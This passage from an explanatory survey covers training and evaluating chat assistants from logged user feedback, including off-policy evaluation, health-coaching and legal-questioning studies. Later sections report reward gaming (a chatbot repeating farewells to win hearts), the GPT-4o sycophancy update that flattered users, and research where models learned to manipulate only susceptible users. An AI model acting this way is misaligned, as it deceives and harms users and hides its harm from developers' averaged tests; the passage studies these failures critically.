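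J(π′) − J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ · A(hₜ, yₜ)], with conversations drawn from π′

If π′ chooses replies with an average advantage of at least zero after every history, the sum can't be negative. With a KL penalty towards the old policy, and estimates of Q that are wrong by at most ε, the average advantage after each history is at least

β · KL − 2ε − δ

where δ is the amount by which training falls short of the best penalised policy. In the parcel example from the first section, β was 0.5 and the divergence 0.30, so improvement is certain if training is exact and every estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. "Every estimate" includes those for replies that nobody has tried, which is where a log gives the least help.

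Several rounds are necessary because Q is the expected return if the old policy finishes the conversation. Suppose looking up a parcel is worth 9 points, but the deployed agent usually refers customers to the carrier instead, so asking for the order number is worth −1 on average. Sending a tracking link at the start is worth 2. In the first round, the agent learns to look up the parcel once it has the number, but also to prefer sending the link at the start. In the second round, asking for the number leads to a lookup and is worth 8. The agent can learn this from the log only if it still sometimes asks for the number.

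For this reason, Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting some conversations with a more varied policy, for instance by prompting the model to use random combinations of tone, reply length and emojis. The observed totals would then reflect the varied policy, so estimating Q for the original policy would require a more complicated procedure.

In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, Jiang and colleagues justified the method mathematically and wrote that they were experimenting with an e-commerce agent on live traffic. The November 2026 version adds tests on six simulated negotiation tasks but reports no results with real users, so only theory and simulation support the claim that the method works between real releases.

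### Estimating a policy's value before release

Each round of such a method exposes customers to a new model. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) studies whether developers can evaluate a new model with feedback that people gave on another model's replies. The basic tool is again the importance weight, w. A common estimate of the new policy's value is

Σ w · r / Σ w

Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. A "doubly robust" estimate starts with a model's predictions of the reward and corrects their average error using the weights. It can be accurate if either the predictions or the weights are right.

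Importance weights become very uneven for long replies, but a developer can evaluate a simpler decision instead. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) keeps the language model fixed and studies only whether it should use a tool, such as web search, and whether it should answer briefly or in detail. With four tool options and two styles, there are only eight actions. The logging policy's probabilities were not available, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with classifiers.

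Seven students used the health coach and rated 280 replies. On a combined score, the researchers estimated the value of always using a tool at 0.304 and of never using one at 0.044, but the difference varied greatly between groups. The table gives the estimated value of always using a tool minus that of never using one. "Objective score" combines tool success with a small engagement measure. Self-efficacy is people's confidence in their ability to handle problems.

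| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Objective score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

People with low health literacy and high self-efficacy did worse on both measures under the policy with the best combined score, so a company that looked only at that score would have chosen a policy that harmed them.

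Even the higher average depends on how the researchers combined the measures. Without group-specific weights, always using a tool did worse than never using one on both the objective score (0.229 against 0.328) and satisfaction. Its total was higher only because tool success was weighted at 50% for people with high health literacy, for whom tools worked well, and at 20% for the others.

With seven people in four groups, at least one group contains a single person, so these results are more useful as an example of how averages can mislead than as a description of health-coaching users. The satisfaction estimates, which are z-scores, are also puzzling. All four policies fall more than 0.6 below zero, even the one that never uses a tool, although replies without tools had received above-average ratings. Ozolcer and Bae estimate values for single turns and make no claim about whole conversations,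 where an unhelpful tool call could affect every later turn.

Another approach is to train a reward model on user reactions and use it to score the new model's replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta, whose chatbot lets users mark a reply with a heart, by training a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live A/B tests.

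None of those ten versions had been trained directly on the heart reward. A model trained on it may learn to exploit the reward model's errors, as in the over-optimisation experiments, and the correlation might then no longer hold. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes testing, separately for each policy, whether an automatic judge's errors average to zero, and checking how well the logs cover the new policy.

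### Reward-on-the-Line: moving to new kinds of dialogue

Developers sometimes want to use an assistant for conversations unlike those in the log. In *Reward-on-the-Line*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on one category of U.S. Supreme Court case, such as criminal or labor law, and tested them on the others. The agent plays a justice who questions the lawyers. Its reward is higher for questions close in meaning to the court's decision, the laws cited and the subject of the case. The reward also depends on how emphatic the lawyer's answer is and whether the justice's next question stays on the subject.

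The researchers trained several Q-networks and measured how often pairs of them picked the same question from a list of candidates. This requires no rewards, so it also works for categories without labels. They found that agreement on new categories was close to a linear function of agreement on the training category:

agreement on new cases ≈ k · agreement on training cases + b

They then multiplied every training reward by k, added b to the last reward of each conversation, and trained the agent again.

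There is no obvious reason for this to find a better policy. The researchers did not discount later rewards, so the procedure turns a conversation's total reward R into kR + b. If k is positive, the ranking of policies does not change. Any improvement must therefore come from side effects on training, such as larger or smaller updates. Networks trained on the same rewards can also share the same mistake, so their agreement does not guarantee quality.

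The measured gains were small. Lin and colleagues' method scored 0.75 on a measure of how closely the agent's top choice matched the justice's actual words, while the best alternatives scored 0.73. On the Craigslist negotiations that *CHAI* used, it scored 0.72 against 0.70. When a language model compared the legal questions for style, the method lost more often than it won against two of the four alternatives. No lawyers judged the questions, and the method does not estimate how well the finished agent will perform.

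### When users' clicks become the reward

The 2020 chatbot study had too few votes for training to increase them. Meta's chatbot had far more users, but only about 0.1% of its replies received a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, then trained two versions of the chatbot on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave predicted hearts a small weight received 9.7% more hearts, and the version that gave them a larger weight received 28% more. At a rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means about 1.3 hearts per thousand replies instead of 1.

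As the weight on hearts rose, the helpfulness score fell further. Both versions also became somewhat less safe, partly because users rarely reward a refusal, even an appropriate one. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and under strong optimisation it learned to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" because users often leave a heart when they end a friendly conversation.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

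Adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives 0.6 to a reply that corrects the user and 0.4 to one that agrees, while the thumbs-based reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-based reward has more than a third of the total weight, the reply that agrees gets the higher combined score.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it trusted the positive results and released the update. It has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the A/B tests look good.

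This failure differs from the one Mukherjee and colleagues criticised, in which methods do not fully use the reward. A better algorithm may help when training ignores useful information in a reward. In the GPT-4o update, however, the thumbs-based reward appears to have influenced the model, so an algorithm that used it more fully would probably have made the sycophancy worse. A developer can distinguish the two failures by measuring both the reward and something independent of it. An unused reward fails to rise in live conversations, whereas a poorly chosen one rises while the independent measure gets worse.

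OpenAI's account is consistent with a poorly chosen reward, but it doesn't establish how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. It has not reported an experiment that removed only that reward.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would address flattery that users enjoy once and later regret, but not flattery that keeps them coming back. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as retention are harder to predict from individual replies.

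Average satisfaction can also miss harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who responded well to manipulation, even when only 2% of users did, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Even a large effect on 2% of users barely changes the result of an A/B test. The experiment shows that such a reward can teach targeted manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this happens in real products.

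*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, suggests that human approval does not always favour flattery. It distinguishes appropriate agreement from agreement with claims that call for correction. In three datasets of human preferences, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but much of this preference concerned valid claims.

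The preference for agreeable replies varied with who judged them. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while in another dataset, annotators from five countries favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. None of the three datasets consists of ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so these figures don't show how strongly those ratings favoured agreement in April 2025.

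Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction can place its personas directly before the question too when the model is in use. Its tests measured how well replies suited the user and followed instructions, but did not separately check whether the model had become too ready to agree.
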